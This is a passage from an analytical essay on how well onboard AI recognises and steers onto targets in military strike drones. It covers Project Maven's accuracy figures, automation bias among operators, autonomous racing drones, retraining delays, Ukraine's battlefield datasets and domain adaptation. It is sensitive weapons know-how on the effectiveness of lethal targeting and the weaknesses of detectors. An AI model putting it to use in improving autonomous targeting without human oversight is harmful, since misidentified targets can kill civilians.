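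Selective publication distorts the record further, even when every video is genuine. Suppose 40 of a unit's 100 strikes hit. If the unit publishes half of the hits and one in 20 of the misses, viewers see 20 hits and three misses, an apparent success rate of 87 percent. Armies also have good reason to hide failures, because an enemy that knew the conditions in which a detector fails could choose its disguises accordingly.

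The army itself often doesn't know why a drone missed. The drone destroys its computer on impact, and jamming may have cut the video before the software took over. To attribute a miss to distribution shift, an investigator would need the final images, the detector's detections and confidence scores, the commands it sent and the model version. Drones that send video through a fibre-optic cable partly solve this because jammers cannot interrupt the signal. A developer could run a detector on those recordings and count the vehicles it missed in snow, in shadow or under nets.

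## Human operators and onboard computation compared

Whether a model's failures should keep it off a drone depends partly on how well a person would do with the same camera in the same few seconds. Pilots and analysts rely largely on intuition, the fast recognition that comes from practice. An experienced pilot can recognize a dark shape under a tree as a vehicle before being able to explain why.

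Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, psychologists who had long disagreed about intuitive judgements, set out when to trust them in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had studied confident experts who were often wrong, and Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions within seconds. They agreed on two conditions. The environment must be regular enough that the cues an expert notices reliably predict what happens next, and the expert must have learned those connections through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether these conditions hold.

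A trained model depends on much the same things as a human operator. It needs a stable relation between images and labels, and it learns from labelled examples where a person learns from feedback. People and models therefore tend to have trouble with the same tasks, though not always to the same degree.

### Practice and feedback in combat tasks

Steering meets both conditions well. An undamaged FPV drone responds to the sticks nearly the same way on every flight, and the pilot sees the result at once. Pilots can also practise cheaply in a simulator.

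Drone pilots get only partial feedback on how well they recognise familiar vehicles. As the drone gets closer, the pilot sees the object better and learns whether the first guess was right. But a pilot who flies past a well-hidden tank usually never finds out, so practice corrects false alarms much better than misses. An analyst who marks objects in recorded footage may not learn about either kind of error.

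Deciding whether a distant person is a soldier or a civilian is harder still. The visible cues are weak, and the crew may never find out after a strike whether they were right. A crew member can make hundreds of these judgements and become more confident without becoming more accurate.

Human intuition depends on regularity, so a sudden change by the enemy can mislead people as well as models. Hudson (2022), in the Washington Post's *Ukraine lures Russian missiles with decoys of U.S. rocket system*, reported that Russian drone operators had mistaken wooden replicas of rocket launchers for real ones. Ukrainian officials said the replicas drew at least ten cruise missiles. The officials had reason to advertise the trick, but the replicas could have fooled the operators without any automated detector being involved.

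People can notice that something is wrong without knowing the cause. In *Sources of Power* (1998), Klein describes a lieutenant whose crew was spraying water on what looked like a kitchen fire. The fire did not respond as he expected, and the room was too hot and too quiet, so he ordered everyone out. The floor collapsed soon afterward because the main fire was in the basement below, which he had not known about.

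A pilot can similarly be suspicious of a launcher that has no crew and no tracks around it, and can circle back or ask for a second opinion. A pilot told by radio that the enemy's new decoys have a visible seam can look for it on the next flight, whereas a developer would normally need pictures of the decoys and time to retrain the detector. These advantages are plausible, but they depend on a clear picture and time to think, and a pilot with seconds left before the link fails may have neither.

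### Project Maven in Somalia, the Philippines and Ukraine

The fullest public record of people and software doing the same recognition work comes from Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in April 2017 to search drone video for objects. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) gives an example of the problem it was meant to solve, in which five people watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter, wrote a book about the project, and most of the public detail comes from her interviews, so the reviews and interviews that repeat it do not independently confirm it.

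Maven sent its first models to Somalia by the end of 2017. They processed each video frame separately, so the marks around objects flickered whenever a model detected something in one frame and missed it in the next. They also marked far too many things. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that analysts found this distracting and soon stopped using the models. Kraus (2026), who reviewed Manson's book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, writes that the operators disconnected the software altogether.

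The project then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to sit with them and adjust the display. One question was whether to mark a person with a box or a coloured blob, since a blob could cover a weapon on the person's shoulder. During a later raid, a model marked someone hiding in bushes whom no one watching had noticed. The episode shows that a model can spot someone people miss, but not how often this happens. Kraus notes that more than half of Maven's detections were still wrong at that stage.

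Manson told The Wire China that the accuracy of models that had become good enough in deserts fell to 30 percent or lower in the Philippines, where the background was green and the objects were different. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, puts the earlier success rate in Afghanistan at 70 percent.

In Ukraine in 2022, the models could not recognise tanks or other objects in snow, and could not tell when a tank had lost its turret, which made them useless for assessing damage. Detection scores dropped to between 10 and 30 percent. The scores began to recover after the Americans collected new satellite images, including pictures of the Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and had the companies retrain the models.

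By May 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was regularly using Maven to pass the locations of possible targets to Ukraine. Kraus reports about 70 locations on some days and a record of 267. These counts show that the system had become useful, but because people checked the detections, they are weak evidence of how accurate the models were on their own.

### Sixty percent against eighty-four

The best-known comparison comes from Manson's 2024 Bloomberg article, *AI Warfare Is Already Here*, which put accuracy in recognising tanks at 60 percent for Maven and 84 percent for human analysts. Later accounts describe these figures differently. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* applies them to "objects" in tests with analysts from the 18th Airborne Corps. Military Times calls the 60 percent an overall figure and says that accuracy falls below 30 percent in conditions such as bad weather or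 poor visibility. The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) gives 60 percent for recognising a tank in good weather and 30 percent in snow.

Two of the accounts seem to conflict on whether the 60 percent figure includes bad weather. None of the three gives the number of images, the time analysts had for each one, or the treatment of false reports. They also omit the analysts' score in snow, which is needed to tell how much of the loss was specific to the software.

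The comparison is still valuable because such figures are rare. Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team had no human baseline, so it found it hard to judge whether its algorithms were better or worse than people. Human judgement was also not always a reliable standard, because some of the military volunteers who labelled Maven's early training images were inconsistent, and a few scrawled expletives on the pictures.

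Newer public accounts mostly report speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published in 2026, says that the Maven Smart System, the software platform built around the project, helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its war with Iran. It calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before, but gives no figure for recognition accuracy. The Brennan Center and Military Times were still relying on the 2024 figures in 2026.

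Manson has said more recently that, after an enormous effort to collect pictures of Chinese ships, Maven's models could recognise a Chinese destroyer in a demonstration, but their accuracy was still lower than anyone wanted. On a drone boat with one camera, a drop of sea spray could interrupt tracking. Manson also told Bateman that attempts to run target recognition on board American drones have so far been unsuccessful, partly because the software was late and hard to fit to different aircraft.

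A less accurate system can still find more targets if it examines more images. The Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) notes that algorithms can outdo people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy. The CSIS account cites a satellite company's estimate that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its imagery.

If the software's 60 percent and the analysts' 84 percent are shares of real tanks found, the division of work greatly affects how many tanks are found. Analysts who have time for only a tenth of the images would find about 8 percent of all the tanks. If the software scans everything and analysts check only what it marks, they would find about 50 percent, since 0.60 × 0.84 is 0.504. If analysts also search every image themselves, together they and the software would find about 94 percent. The last two figures assume that the software and the analysts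 miss tanks independently, which is unlikely, because a net or snow makes a tank harder for both to spot.

Software that preselects images therefore helps a lot when there are too many for people to examine. When people can examine them all, preselection lowers the share of tanks found, in this example from 84 percent to about 50 percent. An FPV pilot watching a single video is closer to the second case.

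### Pilots' eyes and drone software in Ukraine

Accounts from Ukraine also differ on whether pilots or software see more. The Ukrainian officer who reported that pilots saw targets the software missed told Euromaidan Press that he expected this to change with time. Merlin Hipp of Lancelot Systems told the same outlet that the next version of his company's model would be as good as the best pilots because it learned from every mission. He also said the model could soon compete with top pilots in smoke and bad weather.

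The officer was describing tests that had taken place, whereas Hipp was predicting how a product he sells would perform. Neither gave a count of targets. Another manufacturer, Ihor Matviyuk of Aero Center, is less optimistic. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because they are all camouflaged, and that it suits large offensives in which targets are in the open. His estimate deserves some weight because he also sells drones with automatic functions and so has a commercial interest in a higher figure, but it comes from only one company, and he does not say what share a pilot would find.

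### People and networks on distorted images

Laboratory experiments can test people and neural networks on the same pictures. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Temme and colleagues (2018) showed volunteers each picture for a fifth of a second and had them choose one of 16 categories, such as "car" or "bird". Three networks did the same task. The researchers then distorted the pictures in 12 ways, including lower contrast, blur and added noise.

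The networks were about as accurate as people on clear colour pictures but lost accuracy faster as most distortions became stronger. Networks trained on a particular distortion beat people on that one, but the benefit hardly carried over to others. A network trained on pictures with random black and white dots gained little or nothing on another kind of noise, although the two look similar to a person.

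This matches Maven's results, where training in one environment did not prepare the models for the next. The short exposure was meant to limit people to a single glance, so the experiment probably understates how well a pilot does with several seconds of moving video. But the volunteers were rested and not under fire, so they may have done better than a pilot would in combat.

Later models have closed much of this gap. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues compared 52 models with people on 17 sets of unusual or distorted pictures. The best models matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets. The size and variety of the training data seemed to matter most, and some of the strongest models were trained on hundreds of millions of images.

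The result does not carry over directly to a cheap strike drone. The drone's small board limits the size of the model it can run, and none of the pictures showed a six-metre vehicle that covers only a few pixels. The researchers also found that even accurate models got different pictures wrong than people did. This is an argument for using a person and a model together, since a person can correct the model's error only if they do not make the same one.

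### Racing against human champions

Onboard computation has its strongest results in steering. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) raced an autonomous drone called Swift against three human champions. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre indoor course with seven gates. Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest race time, about half a second faster than the best human.

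Swift did all its sensing and computing on board. Visual-inertial odometry estimated its position, and a neural network found the corners of the gates in the camera image. The researchers had given Swift a map of the gates, so each sighting corrected drift in this estimate. A small flight policy then turned the drone's position, speed and orientation and the location of the next gate into commands for thrust and rotation.

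The researchers trained the policy by reinforcement learning in a simulator. They rewarded it for progress towards the next gate and for keeping that gate in view, and penalised it for crashing. Training took less than an hour on one workstation. The researchers then flew the real drone, measured how its movements and position estimates differed from the simulated ones, added these differences to the simulator and trained the policy further.

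The human pilots had a week to practise on the same course. They could see only the video, while Swift also had motion sensors. Swift's delay between sensing and acting was about 40 milliseconds, compared with about 220 for an expert pilot. At 20 metres a second, a drone travels 0.8 metres in 40 milliseconds and 4.4 metres in 220. Pilots partly make up for their delay by anticipating, which is easier with a fixed gate than with a driver who may brake.

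Swift's 15 wins in 25 races show that it was competitive with champions, but not that it was better. If both sides had an equal chance in every race, Swift would still win 15 or more about one time in five. Its faster and more consistent lap times are better evidence of an advantage.

Four of Swift's ten losses followed a collision with the opponent's drone, four followed a collision with a gate, and only two came from flying more slowly. A human pilot who hit something could often carry on if the drone still worked, but Swift had not been trained to recover from a crash. Its vision system also relied on the hall looking as it had during training. Kaufmann and colleagues acknowledge that a change in lighting could make the system fail, whereas the human pilots could cope with such changes.

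In April 2025 a team from Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) won a drone competition in Abu Dhabi. The organisers designed the drones and the course, so the researchers did not control the conditions. The team's drone beat the other autonomous entries and then three human former world champions in a knockout contest.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone, which had one forward-facing camera and motion sensors but no external position tracking. One neural network marked the gates in the camera image. Another, trained by reinforcement learning in simulation, sent commands straight to the motors 500 times a second instead of passing them to a conventional autopilot. The team corrected small errors in the camera's calibration using recordings of its flights and the known shape of the gates. The drone reached about 100 km/h and kept flying despite interference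 in the camera image and movements too violent for its motion sensors to measure.

This result is stronger evidence than Swift's that such steering can work outside its developers' laboratory. But a knockout contest has few races, so it cannot establish how often the drone would beat the same pilots.

Both courses also removed most of the recognition problem. The gates had a known shape and stayed in known places, and nobody disguised them or set up false ones. A strike drone has to find a target whose position and appearance may have changed, often while carrying a heavy warhead that makes fast manoeuvres impossible. The races are evidence for letting software steer in the last seconds, once the target has been correctly identified, but not for letting it choose the target.

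### The claimed rise from 10–20 to 70–80 percent

The largest claimed benefit of onboard software is a higher hit rate. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation, in which it includes guidance over the last stretch of flight, raises the success rate of strikes from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. A person still chooses the target, so the figures compare pilots flying with and without the software. They do not measure whether the software recognises targets better than a pilot does.

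Much of the gain from onboard computation could come from continuing the attack after jamming cuts the link. Suppose that 90 of 100 drones get near the target and jamming then stops 60 of them. If the pilots hit with half of the remaining 30, the success rate is 15 percent. Software that steers no better than the pilots but works without a link would hit with half of all 90, for a success rate of 45 percent. If it also steered better and hit with 80 percent of the 90, the rate would be 72 percent. In this invented example, more than half of the improvement from 15 to 72 percent comes from working without a link.

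The definition of success is also loose. CSIS explains that Ukrainian forces expect a strike within a "reasonable radius" rather than on a specific point. That may be enough against soldiers in the open, but a drone that lands three metres from a tank has probably achieved nothing.

CSIS adds that one or two drones per target are now often enough, instead of eight or nine. This fits the percentages, since a hit takes about eight attempts on average at a 12 percent success rate and between one and two at 75 percent. The agreement is weak confirmation, because one set of figures may have been calculated from the other.

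The baseline success rate of ordinary FPV drones can vary widely. Jakub Jajcay, a former Slovak officer, spent six months in a Ukrainian FPV team in late 2024 and early 2025 and kept his own statistics. In *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck* (2025), he reports that 43 percent of sorties hit the intended target and detonated properly. The rate fell to between 20 and 30 percent when he included missions that his team had to decline because of weather, interference or technical faults. Watling and Reynolds (2025), in *Tactical Developments During the Third Year of the Russo–Ukrainian War*, estimate that 60 to 80 percent of Ukrainian FPV drones fail to reach their target, depending on the crew and the part of the front.

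| Source | Attempts counted | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Strikes without autonomous navigation | 10–20% |
| CSIS | Strikes with it, within a "reasonable radius" | 70–80% |
| Yaroslav Azhnyuk, in the Kyiv Independent | One brigade, before and after using his company's software | 20%, then 80% |
| Jajcay | Sorties flown, with a hit and a detonation | 43% |
| Jajcay | The same, including declined missions | 20–30% |
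| Watling and Reynolds | FPV drones that reach the target | 20–40% |

A success rate of 75 percent is five times CSIS's baseline of 15 percent, but less than double Jajcay's 43 percent. Jajcay's team may have been unusually skilled or faced less jamming. His stricter definition of a hit makes the gap between his rate and CSIS's baseline more striking.

He also found that his team flew most of its sorties against targets that another weapon had already hit. Fewer than 10% of sorties achieved something only an FPV drone could have done. A higher hit rate alone would not change this pattern, because it depends on which targets commanders choose.

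A unit could test the claim fairly by using the same crews and drones and deciding at random, before each launch, whether to switch the guidance on. It would have to count every launch and define a hit in advance. If the true hit rates were 15 percent without guidance and 45 percent with it, about 35 flights of each kind would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A third group could be flown by human pilots over fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot disrupt. If guided drones did no better than this group, the software would be helping by replacing the radio link, not by steering better.

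### Less training for pilots

Onboard guidance also reduces the skill a strike requires. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. According to Jajcay, a basic course for FPV pilots takes about five weeks, and becoming highly proficient can take months.

The two figures don't cover the same training. An operator who has learned in half an hour to select a target and start the guidance may still not know how to launch in wind, find a route around jammers or search a treeline. CSIS notes that courses teach both manual and automatic flying, and that students often master the automatic modes in less than a day. The time saved still matters to an army that loses experienced pilots faster than it can replace them.

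Shorter training could make errors harder to catch. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition, pilots learn to recognise a bad approach or an odd-looking vehicle through many flights with feedback. Pilots who hand control to the software for the last few hundred metres of every flight get less of that practice, and may be less able to take over when the software fails.

### Noticing a model's error in time

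An operator can correct the software only while the link works. If a drone flies at 20 metres a second and jamming begins 300 metres from the target, a pilot who locks on from 1 kilometre away has 35 seconds to notice a mistake, such as the tracking box settling on a burnt-out vehicle. Locking on from 500 metres leaves only 10 seconds. In both cases, nobody can intervene during the last 15 seconds of flight, even if the lock jumps to something else.

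People may not check an automatic aid even when they have time to. Research on over-reliance, often called automation bias, shows that people miss problems the aid fails to flag and follow its advice when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) measured both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* Students in a simulated flight task watched gauges they knew were accurate, and some also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for those without an aid. When it recommended a wrong action, 65 percent followed it even though the gauges contradicted it.

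The participants were students with nothing at stake, but *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of the research, found over-reliance among experts too. It was most likely when people had several tasks at once, and neither practice nor simple instructions to be careful reliably prevented it. A pilot faces similar conditions when watching the battery, the video signal and the radio while a tracker holds the target.

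Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how familiarity with AI affects this tendency in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. The participants were members of the public, so the size of the effect may differ among soldiers. Still, the pattern raises doubts about giving operators only half an hour of training.

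The same difficulty arose in combat in 2003, when an American Patriot air-defence crew shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as an incoming missile, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence (2004), in *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710*, found that the crew had about a minute to decide. Its training had focused on recognising general threats rather than identifying false alarms. The aircraft's identification system had also failed, so the crew lacked evidence that could have corrected the mistake.

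Maven puts similar pressure on people who work away from the front. Manson told Hendrix that people had been present at six points in the cycle leading to a strike, and that with Maven, computers replaced them at three and left them supervising at another. Kraus quotes an officer who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026) reports that adding large language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 to 5,000 a day, and that the ability to verify them is declining.

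The Army's goals leave little time for checking. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the 18th Airborne Corps used the system and about 20 people to match the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff. Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 good decisions an hour, including decisions not to strike. If 20 people shared that work equally and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision. The officer's quick agreement may have been justified if the detections were right, but its speed alone doesn't show whether it was.

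*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to help when people were more accurate than the AI, probably because they were then better at judging when to trust it. Analysts looking for tanks would meet this condition, by Maven's 2024 figures, but a pilot checking the steering of a drone that reacts five times as fast probably would not.

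People seem better at noticing a decline over many detections than an error in a single one. Probasco describes soldiers who saw an algorithm get worse as the weather changed. It still worked, but they knew it could do better and had the developers improve it for different kinds of weather. They could notice the decline because they had many results from similar conditions to compare. The pilot of a strike drone sees one attack at a time, and the video may end before the result is clear.

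## Evidence on retraining and on adaptation during flight

When soldiers notice that a model is performing worse, its developers usually retrain it on recordings of the new conditions. Researchers have also tried software that adjusts to new conditions by itself or warns when images look unfamiliar.

### From a first sighting to an installed model

An update starts when someone notices a change. This can take a while with a detector, because when it misses a tank under a new kind of net, it produces no report to check. A person has to spot the tank in the footage or learn about it from another sensor. The team then collects and labels examples, trains and tests a new model, and installs it on the devices in use.

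The clearest public account of this cycle is of Zvook, a Ukrainian network of microphones that detects drones and missiles. According to CSIS, the network covers about 20,000 square kilometres with stations that cost around $500 each, and a detection typically appears on the army's digital map within 12 seconds. When a new type of drone appears, the team needs about a week to collect enough recordings to train a model on its sound, and then upgrades all the stations remotely.

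The week covers only the collection, so the full delay is longer. Zvook's stations are also stationary and connected, whereas a strike drone's model is stored on a module that may sit in a depot for weeks. If a unit holds a 30-day stock of drones and cannot reload their software, the last one it flies will have a model at least a month old. Changes that require different hardware take even longer. CSIS reports that fitting ZIR's kit to a new type of drone takes several weeks to a month.

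Labelling takes the most human work. The Avengers team's common rules let volunteers and companies share it, and the notes on season and resolution let a developer select only the footage that resembles the new conditions. The team also built models to help people label. These save time on familiar objects, but a model that doesn't recognise a new disguise won't suggest a box around the vehicle, and a hurried labeller may leave it unmarked. A model retrained on that picture then learns to treat the disguised vehicle as background.

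Small specialised models shorten the training step. If only the night footage has changed, the team can retrain the night-camera model without overwriting what the others have learned. However, someone has to choose the right model before each flight, and a drone launched at dusk may need two.

### The cost of a week's delay

A simple calculation with invented figures shows how much delay in updating a drone's model matters. Suppose conditions change every D days, each change makes the model out of date, and an update takes L days. The model is then up to date for 1 − L/D of the time, or never if L is at least as long as D. If an update takes seven days, the model is up to date 77 percent of the time when conditions change every 30 days, but only 30 percent when they change every ten.

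If the model is 80 percent accurate when up to date and 40 percent accurate when out of date, its average accuracy is about 71 percent in the slower case and 52 percent in the faster one. Doubling the delay lowers average accuracy much more when conditions change quickly.

| Conditions change every | Average accuracy, 7-day update | Average accuracy, 14-day update |
|---|---|---|
| 42 days | 73% | 67% |
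| 30 days | 71% | 61% |
| 10 days | 52% | 40% |

The 42-day row is based on a figure from C-UAS Hub's *UK and Ukraine strike three-year drone technology pact*, which says drone designs at the front reportedly change every six weeks. The figure is a rough guide at best, because a new drone design doesn't necessarily affect a detector that looks for tanks, and crews can put up a new net in an afternoon.

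Real changes come at irregular times. If they are random and ten days apart on average, a model with a seven-day delay is current about 50 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent when changes come exactly every ten days, because some of the gaps are long. An enemy who waits for each update before changing does more harm. If enemy crews notice the new model after three days and then change their disguise, each cycle lasts ten days, and the model is outdated for seven of them. Halving the developer's delay to three and a half days raises the share of time the model is current from 30 to only 46 percent, because the enemy's next change also comes sooner.

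The model also assumes that each change reduces accuracy by the same amount. In practice, many vehicles keep their old appearance for months, so an outdated detector still finds them.

### Opening Ukraine's footage to developers

A shared data archive can shorten collection and labelling, and Ukraine opened its own to many more developers in 2026. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ukrainian defense companies to train their own AI models* that domestic firms were getting access to Avengers Labs, a platform built around 5 million labelled battlefield frames. In March, The Straits Times' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies' AI models* reported that allies would get access too. Antoniuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI* that Britain signed an agreement in August and became the platform's first foreign partner.

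British companies work with the footage inside a secure system that doesn't allow downloads, according to *Ukraine's deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). The ministry also removes identifying details and delays the data's release to protect soldiers who are still fighting. In *Ukraine is the first country in the world to open real battlefield data to partners*, the ministry describes the data as continuously updated. The data can be both continuously updated and delayed, but the delay counts towards L. If footage reached a developer 30 days late, no model trained on it could keep up with changes every ten days.

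Brave1 Dataroom, a separate platform that runs on software from the American company Palantir, covers aerial targets. According to the ministry's *Ministry of Defence launches Brave1 Dataroom*, it holds visual and thermal images of targets that include Shahed attack drones, and companies can train and test interception software there after a security check. More than 100 Ukrainian companies were using it when the ministry published *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*, which also states the government's aim of putting computer vision on every front-line drone.

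The largest figure comes from *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026), which reported that the company Enabled Intelligence would train drone models on 500,000 hours of video. At 30 frames a second, that is 54 billion frames, more than 10,000 times as many as Avengers Labs has labelled. If people labelled only one frame from each minute and spent ten seconds on it, the resulting 30 million frames would take about 42 people one year. The number of hours is therefore a poor guide to how much a detector can learn from the footage.

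Frame counts also overstate variety. The ministry says its frames come from tens of thousands of combat flights. If there were 50,000 flights, each contributed 100 frames on average, many showing the same vehicle in the same field.

There is less evidence of results. Antoniuk reports the ministry's claim that systems trained on the data process more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70 percent of enemy targets in real time. "Help identify" could mean that the software found the target alone or that it marked something a person had already seen. The claim also lacks separate figures for familiar and new conditions, which are needed to judge whether the archive helps with distribution shift.

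### More recordings or different ones

Old footage is useful when earlier conditions return. A detector trained only on this summer's flights will need last winter's footage of snow by December. Old footage is much less useful for something new, such as an unfamiliar type of cage, but it can still help indirectly if it shows vehicles in so many settings that the detector learns to ignore the background.

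The acoustic study by Vilhurin and colleagues, which used Zvook's recordings, allows a rough comparison of more data with more varied data. The researchers tuned models for front-line microphones on winter recordings, then ran the final test on spring recordings from combat zones. The table gives F1 scores.

| Model | Winter recordings | Spring combat recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Zvook's existing model | 96.4% | 69.1% |
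| Trained on front-line microphones only | 17.0% | 17.4% |
| With tower microphones added | 91.4% | 49.8% |
| With weights averaged over training | 96.2% | 59.7% |
| With extra noise mixed in | 83.2% | 75.6% |
| Final pair of models, small training set | 97.2% | 81.1% |
| Final pair of models, full training set | 98.2% | 82.2% |

Zvook's existing model missed about 6 percent of the small drones in the winter recordings and 40 percent in the spring ones. The season, the locations and the share of combat recordings all changed, so it is unclear which change caused the increase. CSIS gives a false-positive rate of 1.6 percent for Zvook's network, but that figure does not cover missed drones.

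The full training set had 4,648 clips of small drones, compared with 441 in the smaller set, and more background noise. Training on the full set raised the final score by only 1.1 points. All the training recordings came from field tests away from combat, so the larger set mostly added more of the same kind of sound.

Recordings from another kind of microphone helped far more. Zvook also has microphones on communication towers, which had recorded jets, helicopters and long-range drones but no small drones. Adding these recordings raised the score from 17 to 50 percent. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of variety, because a model that scores 17 percent has more room to improve than one that already scores 81 percent. It still suggests that half a million hours of similar flights would help less with new conditions than one would expect from so much data.

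A large archive can also make new examples rare in training. If a developer adds 500 pictures of a new decoy to 5 million old frames and samples them evenly, one training picture in 10,000 shows the decoy. Vilhurin and colleagues dealt with a similar imbalance by sampling each group in proportion to the square root of its size. In their small set, clips of tower noise outnumbered clips of small drones 113 to 1 (50,000 to 441), and square-root sampling reduced the ratio to about 11 to 1.

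Training only on the new examples causes the opposite problem, known as forgetting. Training adjusts the same weights that encoded the old conditions, and the new data contains no examples that would penalise the network for getting worse at them. When Liezenga and colleagues trained detectors further on aerial images, the detectors lost accuracy on ground-level ones. A developer who retrains for snow should therefore keep some summer footage in the training data.

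### Learning from unlabelled fog

Domain adaptation is meant to avoid the need to label new images. In its unsupervised form, a developer trains the model on labelled images from the old conditions and unlabelled images from the new ones. *Teaching in adverse scenes* applies this method to detecting cars, trucks and buses in drone images taken in fog.

The method first trains a detector on both kinds of image. It hides parts of the foggy images' internal representation and has the network fill them in, so the network learns the structure of foggy scenes without labels. In the next stage, a "teacher" network marks objects in the foggy images, and a "student" network trains on the marks with high enough confidence, called pseudo-labels, as if they were correct.

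A fixed high confidence threshold for accepting pseudo-labels discards most of those on rare or hard objects, and a low one lets in many errors. The method therefore calculates a threshold for each class and moves it towards 0.5 × √(mean confidence) − 0.2 × variance. If the teacher's pseudo-labels for buses have a mean confidence of 0.49 and a variance of 0.05, the target is 0.34, so the student also trains on many buses that the teacher is less confident about because of fog.

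On 2,000 test images with simulated fog, a detector trained only on clear images scored a mean average precision (mAP) of 34.6 percent, and the adapted detector scored 66.9 percent. Most of the gain did not depend on pseudo-labels, since the detector scored 59.5 percent without the teacher that produces them. The adjustable threshold added only 1.5 percentage points over a fixed one.

The test on real fog was much less encouraging. On 600 real images, the same adapted detector scored 37.7 percent, and four competing methods scored between 35.5 and 37.3. The real images were also taken in different places, so fog alone may not explain the low score. The paper gives no score for the unadapted detector in real fog, so it is unknown how much adaptation helped there.

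Two of the reported failures matter for combat. In a scene with both snow and fog, every method missed the buses, which the paper attributes to snow lying on the vehicles. Accuracy also fell drastically in pictures taken from very low altitude, where an FPV drone ends every attack, because the training data contained few or no such pictures.

Pseudo-labels are riskier when an enemy sets out decoys. If a teacher model confidently labels 100 objects as vehicles, and 30 of them are inflatable tanks of a new type, the student model learns from 30 examples that such decoys are vehicles. It will then probably mislabel the next ones with even more confidence. A person who checked a sample of the pseudo-labels could catch the error, but checking would use up some of the time that the method saves.

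The adaptation ran on four powerful graphics cards before the test, and the detector did not change afterwards. Used this way, domain adaptation shortens the update cycle, but someone still has to collect foggy images and install the new model.

### Simulated images and borrowed noise

The fog study also shows the main weakness of synthetic data, which is that, like the simulators used to train flight policies, it includes only the effects its designers thought of. Simulated fog typically fades each pixel according to its distance, but a real foggy flight may also involve droplets on the lens and headlights in daytime. A filter that whitens the ground would not have prepared a detector for buses with snow on their roofs.

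Vilhurin and colleagues had more success with a simpler method. They mixed real background noise, some of it from the front-line microphones, into their training clips, which were also real recordings. This raised recall on the spring combat recordings from 45 to 77 percent but lowered precision from 87 to 74 percent, so the system caught many more drones and raised more false alarms.

A developer could do something similar with images by pasting photographs of vehicles into recent footage of the terrain. This method doesn't require labelled examples of vehicles in that footage. However, the pasted vehicles may have the wrong shadows or sharp edges, and a detector could learn to look for those edges, which would be another shortcut.

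### Adjusting a model in flight

Adaptation in flight would avoid the update delay. It already works for flight control, where a controller such as Neural-Fly can measure its own error many times a second.

A detector gets no such measurement. If it labels a decoy as a tank, the next frame doesn't show that the label is wrong. Methods that adjust a vision model during use, called test-time adaptation, therefore rely on indirect signals.

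One common method updates the mean and standard deviation that a network uses to normalise its internal signals. Suppose a signal had a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in training. In fog, it is 3 for background and 4 for a vehicle. The training values normalise these to −1 and −0.5, which are hard to tell apart. If the network instead uses a mean of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 0.4, measured in the fog, they become −0.25 and 2.25, and the vehicle is again easy to distinguish from the background.

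The same adjustment can fail late in an attack. As the drone closes in, the vehicle fills more of the picture and moves the average towards 4. The vehicle's normalised signal then drops to nearly zero, so the network may lose the target when it is easiest to see.

Another method changes the network's weights to make its predictions more confident. This helps if most predictions are right, because uncertain ones then tend to move towards the correct class. But if the network gives a decoy a 60 percent probability of being a vehicle, the same change may raise it to 80 percent. The network has then learned from its own wrong prediction, and later frames can reinforce the error.

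Changing weights also takes computing power. Calculating the adjustment takes roughly twice as long as the detection itself, so a detector that needs 20 milliseconds for a frame would need about 60 if it also adapted, and video at 30 frames a second allows only 33 per frame. A drone could adapt on every tenth frame, but it would then respond more slowly to new conditions. A detector that has adjusted to snowy fields for ten minutes may also lose accuracy over a town, which is a reason to restore the original weights before each flight.

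Reusable drones have a safer option, which is to collect training data for the next update. When a reconnaissance drone flies closer to an object, its later, clearer pictures can be used to label the earlier ones. The developer can check these labels on the ground before adding them to the update. A strike drone takes equally useful pictures on its approach, but they are usually destroyed with it unless the video reaches the pilot.

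### Warnings, false alarms and a dead link

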